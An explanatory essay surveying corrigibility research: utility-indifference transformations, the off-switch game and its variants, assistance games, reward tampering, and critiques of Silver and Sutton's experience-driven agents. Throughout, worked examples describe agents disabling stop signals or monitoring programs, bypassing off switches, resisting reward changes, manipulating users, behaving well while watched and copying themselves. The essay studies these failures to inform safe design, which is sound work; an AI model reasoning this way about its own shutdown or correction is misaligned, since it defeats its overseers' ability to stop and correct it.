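The transformation discourages the agent from disabling a stop signal only because doing so reduces its reward. If unplugging the signal doesn't reduce reward, it scores the same as doing the task, and the theorem allows either. Hudson therefore advises designers to make sure that disrupting an update channel always reduces reward at least slightly.

An agent that works through computers may be able to block correction with a single command, and could even gain reward by doing so. If deleting a monitoring program freed memory worth 0.1 to the task, the agent would score 10.1 plus the bonus if it deleted the program and 10 plus the bonus if it left the program alone. To deter the agent, the reward it loses by blocking correction also has to be larger than the errors in its estimates. In the example, an agent that undervalued the task by 2 would unplug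 the signal even though doing so lowers its score by 1.

Refusals must work reliably and must not reduce the agent's reward. If the operator sends a stop signal half of the time and one refusal in five fails, doing the task while refusing is worth 10 × 0.9 = 9, the same as unplugging. If refusals were any less reliable, unplugging would be better. Hudson suggests calculating the score as if the refusal had succeeded.

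The agent can't refuse a power cut, so the transformation doesn't remove its motive to prevent one. Hudson acknowledges that this motive remains for every channel the designers have not designated. An agent that expects people to use the designated channels first may see less need to guard against the others. But an operator needs the power switch most when the designated channels have failed, and the agent could still gain by disabling the switch.

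### Telling a correction from ordinary learning

Hudson's theorem assumes an agent that already knows the best policy for its goal and keeps that goal until an update arrives. A continual learner changes all the time, and in a large neural network, the same adjustment can change both the agent's abilities and its goal.

Hudson proposes sending the adjustments made during a task through a designated channel as well. Otherwise the agent might learn to avoid experiences that would change it. If the agent refuses an adjustment, the designers can save it and add it to the next one the agent accepts.

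This can discourage exploration. Suppose routine work is worth 10, and trying a new method is worth 8 if the agent learns nothing from it and 12 if it does. A score that assumes the agent refuses all adjustments would rate the new method at 8, below routine work, even though the agent would in fact learn from it, making it worth 12.

To allow for updates that improve an agent's abilities, Hudson uses the value of accepting or refusing, whichever is higher. The new method would then score 12. But Hudson's proof relies on using the value of refusing, which makes the score independent of whether updates change the goal. With the higher value, the score can depend on an update going through, so the proof doesn't directly cover this version.

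Designers could avoid the difficulty by storing the reward function separately and treating only changes to it as goal updates. The agent could then revise its Q-values freely. This would work for the cart, whose reward function is written down, but not for a network whose goal is spread across the same parameters as its knowledge.

### The simulation objection

In a comment on Hudson's post, a reader named Adrià objected that the agent must first learn its Q-values in an environment where it isn't corrigible. This could take many training steps, which Adrià thought "seems feasible only if it's a simulation". Hudson replied that designers could speed this up by starting from a pretrained model with a good model of the world. Hudson agreed that training outside a simulation is difficult, but considered this a problem for training advanced AI in general.

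The reply is only partly convincing. Any agent that learns by trial and error will make mistakes, but this method also requires it to ignore some of the operator's attempts to correct them. Starting from a pretrained model would reduce how often this has to happen, but Ineffable Intelligence wants its agent to learn without human data, so it could not use a model trained on human text. The agent could learn its first estimates in a simulation, but checking what refusal is worth in the real world would mean ignoring real stop orders.

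## The off-switch game

Utility indifference and Hudson's transformation keep an agent from losing reward when its operator corrects it. Another approach gives the agent an incentive to accept correction. If an agent tries to do what its operator wants but is unsure what that is, the operator's attempt to stop it is evidence that it is about to make a mistake. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proved that such an agent would leave its off switch working if the operator uses the switch rationally.

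### The rules of the game

A robot is considering an action that would be worth U to its operator. The operator knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass the off switch, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The operator then either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

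The robot and the operator share these payoffs, so the robot has no reward of its own to pursue at the operator's expense. This makes the game an assistance game, in which a machine tries to maximize a person's payoff but doesn't fully know what the person wants and has to infer it from the person's behavior.

Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the robot waits and the operator stops the action only if it is bad, waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 on average. The robot does better by waiting, even though it was fairly confident the action was good.

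### Why the robot waits

Let π(U) be the probability that the operator lets the action go ahead when it is worth U. The robot's incentive to wait is:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

The first term is the value of waiting. The second is the most the robot can expect without the operator, either by acting or by switching itself off. In the example, Δ is 8 − 4 = 4.

A rational operator allows the action if U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, with such an operator, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

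The proof compares the options for each possible value of U. If U is positive, the operator allows the action, so waiting yields U, the same as acting. If U is negative, the operator stops the action, so waiting yields 0, the same as switching off. Waiting therefore always matches the better of acting and switching off, because the operator's decision depends on whether U is positive. A robot that doesn't wait has to choose between them without knowing this.

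Waiting is still better if the robot is very confident. If it thinks the action is good with probability 0.99, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting 9.9, so the incentive to wait falls from 4 to 0.2. The incentive disappears when the robot is certain. A robot certain that the action is worth 4 gets 4 by acting and cannot get more by waiting. It gets less by waiting if there is any chance that the operator will stop it. A corollary of the theorem states that, for a robot certain of the operator's preferences, waiting is optimal only if the operator is rational. Hudson's transformation doesn't need this uncertainty, because it rewards the agent for accepting correction even if the agent is sure of its goal.

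### Operators who make mistakes

Now suppose the operator presses the switch at random one time in five. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, less than the 4 from acting, so the robot bypasses the switch.

An operator who gives the wrong answer one time in five is much more useful than one who presses at random, because random presses carry no information about U. They approve a good action with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.2, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 20 = 5.6. For an error rate of e, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, and the robot should wait as long as e is below one third.

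Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their model, the operator allows the action with probability:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

The operator is rational when β is close to 0 and chooses almost at random when β is very large. In the example, an operator with a β of 10 approves the good action 73% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time, which makes waiting worth about 5.4. With a β of 20, the operator approves them 62% and 27% of the time. Waiting is then worth about 3.9, so the robot acts without asking.

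If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive becomes:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′(U) is how quickly the chance of approval rises with U, and C is the event that the operator overrules what the robot would have done alone. The first term is the value of the information in the operator's decisions, which is greater if the robot is more uncertain or if approval depends more strongly on U. The second is what the robot would lose by waiting if those decisions were random. In the paper's example, a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and the value of the information is too low to justify waiting. The car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so offering the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

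In practice, the robot's beliefs may not be normally distributed and the operator's mistakes may not follow this curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) shows that, for any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes, the robot's best choice depends on only five numbers. These are the probability that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the probability that the operator decides correctly in each case. If the operator approves good actions with probability g and stops bad ones with probability b, waiting in the example is worth 8g − 4(1 − b). This exceeds 4, the value of acting immediately, when the harm the operator prevents, 4b, is greater than the benefit the operator blocks, 8(1 − g). If the operator stops every bad action but also half of the good ones, waiting and acting are worth the same.

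Wängberg and colleagues derived this result by treating a mistaken operator as someone who rationally tries to minimize their own utility. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) call this assumption counterintuitive in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*. It is an odd description of a person, but it doesn't affect the calculation, because with only two options a mistake always means picking the worse one.

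Benavoli and colleagues also objected that the robot in this model never learns the operator's preferences. In their version, the operator sends the robot noisy comparisons, such as a preference for one risotto recipe over another, and the robot estimates a utility function from them. In 1,000 simulations with 30 comparisons each, a robot that kept only its best estimate never deferred to the operator, whereas robots that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. Ordinary Q-learning has the same limitation because it stores one number for each action and no measure of that number's uncertainty.

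### Confidence and the cost of asking

As a robot learns what its operator wants, it becomes less uncertain and therefore less tolerant of the operator's mistakes. When it thinks an action is good with probability 0.8, it will wait for an operator who errs up to 33% of the time. At a probability of 0.99, it will wait only if the operator errs less than 2% of the time.

Asking may also reduce utility, if only by taking the operator's time. The less confident robot would accept a loss of up to 4 to ask a rational operator, but the more confident one would accept a loss of only 0.2. Benavoli and colleagues proved that if communication reduces utility at all, a robot certain of the operator's utility never defers, even to a rational operator.

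*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) examined the assumptions that the game is played once, that the human is rational, and that feedback is free. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the off-switch game.) The paper found that small changes to these assumptions can produce a robot that resists correction, but it also found signs of a looser kind of corrigibility that may still prevent the worst outcomes. The numbers in the example fit this view, because a robot has most reason to wait when it sees a real chance of serious harm.

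Competition can give an agent another reason not to wait for human approval. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether agents that would each be corrigible alone remain corrigible as a group. If two rival systems each expect the other to act without asking, both may act, because waiting could give the rival an advantage.

Designers could try to preserve the incentive by making the robot more uncertain than its evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this and found that it makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. Such a robot asks more often but is worse at choosing what to propose.

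### Agents that receive reward from their environment

The theorem assumes a robot that tries to maximize the operator's utility and treats the operator's decision as evidence about that utility, so it does not cover an agent that simply maximizes the reward it receives from its environment.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the robot never has a positive incentive to wait if it treats the operator as an ordinary part of its environment, like lightning that might strike it. Suppose it assumes that the operator allows the action with a fixed probability p, whatever U is. Waiting is then worth p × E[U], which can't exceed the larger of E[U] and 0. The same calculation gave waiting a value of 3.2 in the example with random presses.

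The standard treatment of reward also removes the uncertainty that the theorem depends on. As the paper notes, an agent in an MDP that cannot learn more about its reward function behaves exactly as it would if it used the average reward. In the example, the agent would replace the possible values of 10 and −20 with 4 and act as if it were certain.

An experience-driven agent could still discover that operators tend to press the switch in some situations and not in others. But it would learn how this affects its reward, and that reward may not match what the operator wants. Extending the example, suppose the agent faces the choice many times and the operator stops every bad action. If the agent's reward correctly measures U, it earns an average of 4 by acting and 8 by waiting, so it learns to wait. Now suppose the sensor that measures its reward fails to detect the harm and records 10 for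 the bad action too. The operator still stops the agent one time in five, so it earns an average of 8 by waiting but 10 by acting, and it learns to bypass the switch.

In the second case, the operator's decisions contain as much information about U as before, but the agent ignores that information because its reward no longer depends on U. A reward learner would therefore tend to defer when its reward agrees with the operator's wishes and to resist when it doesn't, which is when the operator most needs the switch. A robot in an assistance game would treat both the sensor reading and the operator's decision as evidence about U. If it knew the sensor could miss some kinds of harm, it could still conclude that it should stop.

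A simulated learning agent in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) shows the same conflict between reward and supervision. The agent earned a reward of its own, which a supervisor could interrupt, and a separate reward for serving the supervisor's requests. In its training world, switching the supervisor off earned more reward whenever the reward for serving a request was less than about 0.82 times the agent's own reward per step. When its own reward was high and the supervisor intervened by stopping it, the agent frequently switched the supervisor off in all five runs of each version. It almost never did so when the supervisor corrected it instead. The agent might therefore tolerate some forms of supervision and disable others, depending on how much reward it loses to each.

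Clark (2026) notes in *The Veto Variable* that an agent's incentive to avoid a human override can reverse if the agent is uncertain about its goal. An experience-driven agent may be very uncertain about how to earn reward, but that doesn't make it uncertain whether reward is its goal.

### Keeping the payoff hidden

In an assistance game, the robot maximizes a payoff that it never observes. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) makes this an explicit rule. The robot sees the outcome of an action but not the number representing how much the operator values it, since that number would reveal the operator's preferences. Silver and Sutton's agent would receive such a number continually.

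This gives the agent another way to learn about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their result may fail if the off switch is not the robot's only source of information. The robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs from another source, and decide for itself.

Suppose the robot can repeat the action in the example on 100 days, and the action has the same value every day, which the robot learns the first time it acts. With a rational operator, waiting every day is worth 100 × 8 = 800. If the robot instead bypasses the switch on the first day and continues only if the result is good, it can expect 4 + 99 × 8 = 796. The operator's help is therefore worth only 4 in total. If the operator makes a mistake on 1% of days, waiting every day is worth 788, so the robot does better by bypassing the switch and learning from the result. In the single game, waiting is the better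 choice unless the operator's error rate exceeds 33%.

The robot could also ask on the first day and ignore the switch after that. Once it has seen what the action is worth, it is certain of U, and under the corollary it has no reason to wait for an operator who might make a mistake. An irreversible action is different, because the robot cannot safely learn its value by trying it.

Designers could try to build an experience-driven agent that treats its reward as evidence about the operator's wishes instead of as its goal. Letting user feedback adjust the reward, as Silver and Sutton propose, is a step in this direction. Solving assistance games is also becoming more practical. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) describes AssistanceZero as the first scalable method. It helps a person build things in Minecraft, where the person could have any of more than 10^400 goals. But in an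 assistance game, human behavior is the ultimate source of information about the goal. An agent that learns without human data, as Ineffable Intelligence intends, would at some point have to start learning from people to act as the assistant in such a game.

### When the robot knows more than the operator

The off-switch game assumes that the operator knows exactly what the action is worth. In practice, a capable robot may know things about the action that the operator doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) showed that a robot may then bypass the switch even if it shares the operator's goals and the operator is perfectly rational.

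In one of their examples, the robot has code that would delete some files for the operator. The operator knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the robot knows whether the code is of a legacy or a modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it has the following values:

| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
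|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the robot always waits, the operator has to decide without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the operator stops it, which is worth 0. On version 2.0, running it is worth 2 on average, so the operator allows it. The average value over both versions is 1.

They do better if the robot runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. Running legacy code is worth 1 on average. With modern code, the operator stops the robot on version 1.0 and allows it on version 2.0, for an average of 2.5. The overall average is 1.75. But the robot now also runs legacy code on version 2.0, which loses 1, and the operator has no chance to stop it.

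Garber and colleagues proved that if the operator knows everything the robot knows, the robot can always wait without reducing the payoff. If the robot knows everything the operator knows, it never needs to wait. Between these extremes, the robot may wait less often when the operator is given more information, the robot is given less, or the two can exchange a limited number of messages. An experience-driven agent would probably fall between the extremes, since it might know far more than its operator about a chemical reaction but less about which risks the operator would accept.

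A robot with private information can also fail to ask because it expects the operator to approve. In Tong's example, a warehouse robot is about to take an item from a high shelf at speed when its sensors detect a broken bracket. Going ahead is worth −840, but would be worth 430 if the bracket were intact. The operator can't see the bracket and thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so they would expect the action to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and approve it. Asking reduces the payoff by 100 and wouldn't change the decision, so the robot goes ahead, and the load will probably fall into the aisle.

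This happens even though the robot shares the operator's payoff. The operator would stop the robot if both understood that it asks only when it has found a danger, because the request would then be a warning. Tong therefore recommends interfaces that make requests credible, for example by making them rare. The operator could also learn to recognize the danger over repeated rounds, from accidents or from the robot's requests.

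Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes the robot in Garber and colleagues' game corrigible in a single round by ranking several separate rewards, so the result doesn't depend on uncertainty about what the operator wants.

### Disputes over the guarantee

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote "The Off-Switch Game", has presented the result as an important step toward "provably beneficial AI". Neth (2025) argues in "Off-Switching Not Guaranteed" that the result rests on assumptions that real agents are unlikely to meet.

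In Neth's main example, an assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. It thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer always reflects her preferences. But her answer might be misleading because she misunderstands the question, deceives herself about what she wants, or has a strategic reason to lie. If this happens with probability e, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, so the assistant should book without asking if e is more than about 1.2%.

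Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared deferring to gathering free information, which can never make an ideal decision maker worse off on average. Neth points out that a robot that defers also gives up the option of ignoring the answer. An agent can therefore value information from its operator without being willing to obey. If 2% of answers were misleading, for example, the assistant would lose nothing by hearing Alice's answer, but it would book the hotel whatever she said.

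Neth adds that even free information has value only for certain kinds of agent. An agent whose decision rule gives extra weight to the worst outcome may avoid evidence that could mislead it. The standard proof also assumes that the agent is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so a realistic agent should allow for mistakes in its updating.

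One reply is that a robot should overrule a person who is probably mistaken, as with the toddler in the car. Neth accepts that this can be rational, but notes that it makes the robot's obedience depend on its prior, the beliefs it starts with. A robot with a strange prior could conclude that its operator was mistaken when the operator was right. The game was supposed to help designers who can't write down the correct reward function, but writing down the correct prior may be just as hard.

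Neth argues that even if such failures are rare, a single one could be irreversible. Russell gives the example of a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. Neth also sees no good reason to expect misleading answers to be rare.

Neth's argument shows how little operator error may be enough to remove the robot's incentive to wait. It doesn't refute the theorem, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already shown that operator mistakes can have this effect. The limit on the error rate is 33% in the example with values of 10 and −20, but 1.2% in the hotel example, because the assistant there has much less to lose by acting on its own. An operator who doesn't know the robot's beliefs can't tell which limit applies.

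Carey made a similar objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017). An off switch is supposed to protect people if the designers made a mistake, so it should still work when the mistake is in the robot's beliefs or its model of the operator's utility. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Carey's work, suggests looking for systems that shut down as long as one small, verified module is correct. The off-switch game doesn't offer this protection, because an error in the prior can make the robot ignore the switch.

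Another option is to make the stop command independent of whether a particular action is good. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models the shutdown problem as an assistance game in which the command is an emergency stop. The command's utility doesn't depend on the task, so the robot can't disregard it just because the task looks valuable.

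### Learning from reward when to ask

Overman and Bayati's Oversight Game comes closer to modeling an experience-driven agent because its agent learns from rewards to defer, without needing to be uncertain about anyone's preferences. At each step, a pretrained policy proposes an action, and the agent chooses whether to carry it out ("play") or request oversight ("ask"). At the same time, the human chooses whether to "trust" the agent or "oversee" it. The human can correct the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the human oversees.

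The main theorem concerns an agent that switches from asking to playing in one state. Under two conditions, a switch that benefits the agent doesn't harm the human. The first is that the game has a potential function, a single quantity that rises or falls by the same amount as each player's value when that player changes policy. The second is that the human doesn't benefit merely from being asked.

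The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the human the same reward. Anything that benefits one then benefits the other, so the theorem becomes trivial, and the hard part is choosing the reward. Overman and Bayati use a shared reward that subtracts a large penalty for each unsafe action and small penalties for asking and overseeing.

This was tested on a grid where the pretrained policy knew an efficient route to a goal. Lava was added across the route in three places after pretraining. The human could recognize lava but didn't know the way, and corrected the agent by picking a safe move at random. At first, about 15% of runs involved a safety violation. Within 2,500 rounds of training, the violations had stopped, and the agent and the human were intervening on about 28% of steps.

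Another experiment used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant had to use software tools with incomplete instructions. In one, a user asks it to place a first trade without saying what to buy or how much. Separate copies of a language model with about 30 billion parameters learned to play the agent and the human. On 30 scenarios held back from training, the agent asked the human at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones. The model playing the human oversaw 99.8% of the risky steps and 2.7% of the safe ones.

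These results show that reward can teach an agent when to ask, but the designers had already specified which actions were unsafe. On the grid, the penalty for an unsafe action was 50, and the combined penalty for asking and overseeing was 0.2. If asking would prevent a violation, and we ignore later steps, it is worthwhile when the chance of a violation is above 0.2/50 = 0.4%. If the designers had left lava off the list of unsafe actions, asking about it would have brought a penalty and no benefit, and the agent would have learned to walk through it. An agent in the original off-switch game could still learn about a danger its designers had missed, because the operator's decision would be evidence of it.

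The layer that decides when to ask is also rewarded for safety and penalized for oversight, but its reward does not include the original task. The policy that proposes actions stays frozen. An experience-driven agent would keep learning from its task reward, and if that reward also influenced the decision to ask, the agent and the human would no longer have identical rewards.

Overman and Bayati proved a weaker guarantee for this case. If each player's reward differs from a shared reward by at most κ per step, a switch from asking to playing that benefits the agent can lower the human's return by at most 4κ/(1 − γ). With κ = 0.1 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, the limit is 40, nearly as much as the penalty for walking into lava. With γ = 0.999, it is 400. The guarantee therefore weakens as the agent plans further ahead, unless its reward matches the human's more closely.

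## Rewards adjusted by user feedback

If an agent's reward differs from what people want, they could adjust the reward while the agent learns. Silver and Sutton propose this for experience-driven agents and count it as a safety benefit. It would let people correct the agent's goal, but whether the agent would interfere with these corrections depends on how it plans for changes to its reward.

### How the reward would work

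People usually rate a language model's answers before anyone has acted on them. Silver and Sutton argue that an agent trained on such ratings cannot discover strategies that the raters undervalue. They would instead compute the reward from measurements taken after the agent acts, such as costs, sales or carbon dioxide levels. People could supply some of these measurements, for example by reporting whether a cake tasted good or how tired they were after exercise.

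Silver and Sutton think that a single measurement might be enough to produce a capable agent, but not one that users can direct. They therefore suggest a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with its user and its environment and gives out a reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. In its simplest form, it would be a weighted sum:

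reward = w₁ × steps + w₂ × hours of sleep + w₃ × heart-rate score

User feedback would change the weights. If the user reported feeling exhausted, w₁ might fall and w₂ might rise. The agent would constantly learn to earn more reward under the current weights, while a slower process would adjust the weights to make the user more satisfied. Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimization and expect a small amount of human data to guide a large amount of autonomous learning.

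Silver and Sutton's main safety claim is that people could correct a badly chosen reward function step by step. They use Bostrom's example of an AI that makes paperclips until it has used up all of the Earth's resources, and argue that signs of human concern would change an adjustable reward function before that happened. They compare this to the way people revise the goals they set for one another, and acknowledge that adjusting the reward doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. They also expect an agent to notice when its behavior upsets people and to change that behavior. A reward maximizer would do so only if upsetting people lowered its reward.

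Another claimed benefit is that physical experiments take time, which may slow an AI's efforts to improve itself. A drug trial cannot finish overnight, however good the AI's designs are. But feedback is delayed too. If a treatment causes harm only after a year, the user cannot report it until then, and the agent may already have recommended the treatment to many other people.

In their 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton and Javed discussed how an agent that never stops learning can keep its knowledge correct. Developers check what a language model has learned and then freeze it. Sutton wants a mind that keeps its own knowledge coherent, and Javed wants agents to correct their own models of the world without waiting for a person to find the error. This can work for predictions, because the agent can compare them with what actually happens. It has no such check on its reward function,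 so if the function is wrong, the agent still earns a high reward and somebody else has to notice the problem.

### Byrnes's objection

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2025) agrees that powerful AI will probably come from agents like these, but argues that the plan for directing them would fail. An agent rewarded for the user's steps could attach the user's tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for sleep could drug the user. A sufficiently capable agent could force the user to exercise forever and prevent the user from switching it off or changing its goal. If its task were to help someone learn Spanish over five years, it could copy itself to earn or steal money for tutors, or bribe whoever ran the final exam.

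User feedback should catch such behavior. On Google DeepMind's podcast, in a passage that Byrnes quotes, Silver described a system that aims to support human well-being and understands people's signs of distress. If its paperclips began to upset people, it would optimize a different combination of signals. Silver added that "we're not there yet" and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

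Byrnes replies that if feedback affects the reward, the agent can get more reward by forcing or manipulating people into giving good feedback. He adds that adjusting the weights doesn't help if every possible setting rewards something dangerous, and calls a reward function with 100 adjustable weights a "100-dimensional snake pit". He supports this with examples of very capable agents rather than a proof. A weak agent could do little harm under most settings, so the danger depends largely on whether people can find a good reward function before their agents become strong.

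Developers now train an agent and watch what it does. If it misbehaves, they switch it off and change the reward. Byrnes expects this approach to keep working for some time and to produce profitable products. It would fail once an agent could plan well enough to treat the developers' intervention as an obstacle. Such an agent might behave well while the developers watched and meanwhile copy itself to other computers.

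Good behavior would also be weaker evidence of good intentions in a reinforcement learner than in a language model, which picks up human habits directly from human text. If a reinforcement learner sees a man queue for ice cream, it learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but this gives it no reason to queue unless it already wants ice cream. Learning what people want would similarly help it predict and persuade them without making it want the same things.

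A designer might put a language model inside the reward function to interpret the user's wishes. *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), a later essay by Byrnes, stresses that designers write reward functions in code, not in natural language. Byrnes thinks adding a learned component changes how an agent can exploit the reward but doesn't prevent the agent from exploiting it. Rewarding only the next hour's results would reduce the incentive to gain power, but it would also give up the long-term goals that Silver and Sutton want their agent to pursue.

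### Would ordinary debugging be enough?

In the comments on Byrnes's post, one reader suggested that developers might have to solve this problem just to make their agents useful. If a company ran a million AI researchers that learned to write impressive papers about methods that don't work, it would gain nothing from them, and its progress would stall until it found a better reward.

The same reader noted that AlphaZero and similar systems succeeded in games, where it is easy to set a reward that an agent can't cheat. This matters for Silver's company, which, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, wants to build superintelligence with the methods DeepMind used for games. Silver and Sutton themselves say that agents of that era did not move from simulation to open-ended problems with ill-defined rewards.

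Byrnes thinks a simple reward button would get around the company's difficulty. A person would press it only after confirming that the work succeeded. If the task was to earn a billion dollars, the person would wait until the money had arrived and an investigation had found nothing wrong. The person wouldn't need to know how to do the work, just as people can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. An agent able to learn from such rare rewards would stop writing useless papers. But its goal might still be to get the button pressed, in which case it would take control of the button once it could.

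Debugging would therefore correct only flagrant misbehavior that people notice and can still punish. If users notice nine kinds of cheating out of ten, debugging leaves the tenth. Byrnes and the reader disagreed about how much misbehavior would remain. The reader thought that checking a solution is usually much easier than finding one. Byrnes thought that safety research is an exception, because experts have disagreed for years about which arguments are correct.

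Another reader doubted that an agent would learn to coerce people, because while its values were forming it would be too weak to succeed and would receive negative feedback for trying. Byrnes answered that a chess program can learn early on that losing its queen is bad and still discover when to sacrifice it. Humans likewise invented video games and fentanyl, which trigger old innate rewards in new ways. The reader thought it more likely that the agent would learn a complicated proxy for reward, which would lead it astray in unfamiliar situations. The reader suggested a better example of a badly specified reward, in which an agent presents a convincing solution it doesn't expect to work because people reward this more than an admission of failure. An agent could learn to do this without having any power over its users.

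Continual learning would correct some mistaken goals, such as the parcel cart's habit of following a lamp. Byrnes agrees, except for irreversible actions and experiences that the agent deliberately avoids. Both exceptions apply to goal updates, since an agent could permanently disable the feedback channel or avoid the people who use it.

Another reader suggested Silver might argue that researchers would have time to improve the plan before any agent could do catastrophic damage. Byrnes answered that nobody yet knows whether the problem has a solution, though he guesses it does. Continual learning may also make each correction harder to apply. Javed wants people to be able to teach their own copies of a model instead of sharing one set of updates with thousands of others. A developer who fixed a fault in one copy could not then assume the fix would work in the rest.

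### Three responses to a change of reward

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which kinds of agent have a reason to interfere with their reward function. Let Θₜ be the reward function in force at time t, and R(Sₜ; Θₜ) the reward it gives for state Sₜ. A standard agent maximizes the reward it will actually receive:

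E[R(S₁; Θ₁) + R(S₂; Θ₂) + R(S₃; Θ₃) + …]

If the user changes the reward function tomorrow, this agent scores tomorrow's events by the new one. It can therefore gain by getting the user to choose a function that is easy to satisfy.

The alternative is to score every future state by the present reward function:

E[R(S₁; Θ₁) + R(S₂; Θ₁) + R(S₃; Θ₁) + …]

An agent of this kind also has to predict its own future actions. A change-aware agent expects to follow whichever reward function is in force at the time. A change-blind agent assumes that it will go on pursuing the present one. (Everitt and colleagues call them "TI-considering" and "TI-ignoring", where TI stands for time-inconsistency.)

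Suppose a fitness coach earns reward for walking this week, and the user plans to switch the reward to sleep next week. A week of walking lessons produces 10 points for walking and none for sleep. A week of sleep lessons produces 6 points for sleep and 2 for walking. The coach can hide the settings page, which loses it 1 point this week but keeps the reward on walking. It can also give up 3 points to persuade the user to reward it for messages read. It could then earn 20 points next week by sending messages, but the user would do no walking.

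| Choice this week | Standard agent | Change-aware agent | Change-blind agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the user switch to sleep | 10 + 6 = 16 | 10 + 2 = 12 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| Hide the settings page | 9 + 10 = 19 | 9 + 10 = 19 | 9 + 10 = 19 |
| Persuade the user to reward messages | 7 + 20 = 27 | 7 + 0 = 7 | 7 + 10 = 17 |

The standard agent manipulates the user. If it couldn't do that, it would hide the page. If sleep lessons earned 12 points, however, it would favor the switch. The change-aware agent resists the switch because it predicts that the switch would make it stop working on walking. Similarly, a person might avoid an addictive drug to keep it from changing what they want.

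The change-blind agent lets the switch happen. It wrongly expects to earn 10 points for walking next week whatever the user does, so it is indifferent to the change. Only the effort of hiding the page keeps it from interfering. As with Hudson's transformation, the agent would interfere if that saved it any effort.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function rewards rocks. The user corrects the reward function if the agent passes by, and the agent can also change it by stepping on certain tiles. A standard agent's best policy is to make both objects rewarding and collect both. A change-aware agent avoids the user and the tiles and collects rocks. A change-blind agent doesn't avoid the user, so it receives the correction and collects diamonds.

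### Which kind Silver and Sutton's agent would be

Silver and Sutton describe a world model that predicts future reward and future conversations with the user. Everitt and colleagues' standard agent also plans with predicted rewards. If the model learned that certain conversations lead to a reward function that gives higher rewards, the agent would have a reason to start them. A designer could avoid this by having the model predict only steps, sleep and heart rate, then applying the reward function's current weights to those predictions.

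An agent that learns Q-values would need a similar change. If its records contain the rewards it received, it treats a switch that lowers its reward like any other loss and learns to avoid whatever led to the switch. The designer could make it change-blind by storing the measurements, recalculating past rewards whenever the weights change, and leaving the weights out of the agent's description of its state. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may be naturally change-blind and some forms of Sarsa change-aware, but whether they are depends on how the agent records a change of reward.

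Silver and Sutton also mention in a footnote that one could view user feedback as the agent's single overall reward, which it maximizes by building and adjusting reward functions for itself. Such an agent would have the fixed goal of getting good feedback, and changing the weights would alter only how it pursued that goal.

The slower process can cause problems even if the agent is change-blind. Suppose the process compares two settings of the weights. With the first, the coach gives honest advice and users rate their satisfaction at 7 out of 10. The second rewards frequent use of the app, which leads the coach to flatter users, and they rate their satisfaction at 9. The process adopts the second setting, although no part of the system planned to deceive anyone.

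### What each design gives up

A change-blind agent doesn't prepare for its next goal. A change-blind coach wouldn't install a sensor that would lose it 1 point this week but raise its sleep score by 3 points next week. A change-blind agent also doesn't protect its reward function from accidents or intruders. A change-aware agent would, but it would also protect its reward function from its own operator.

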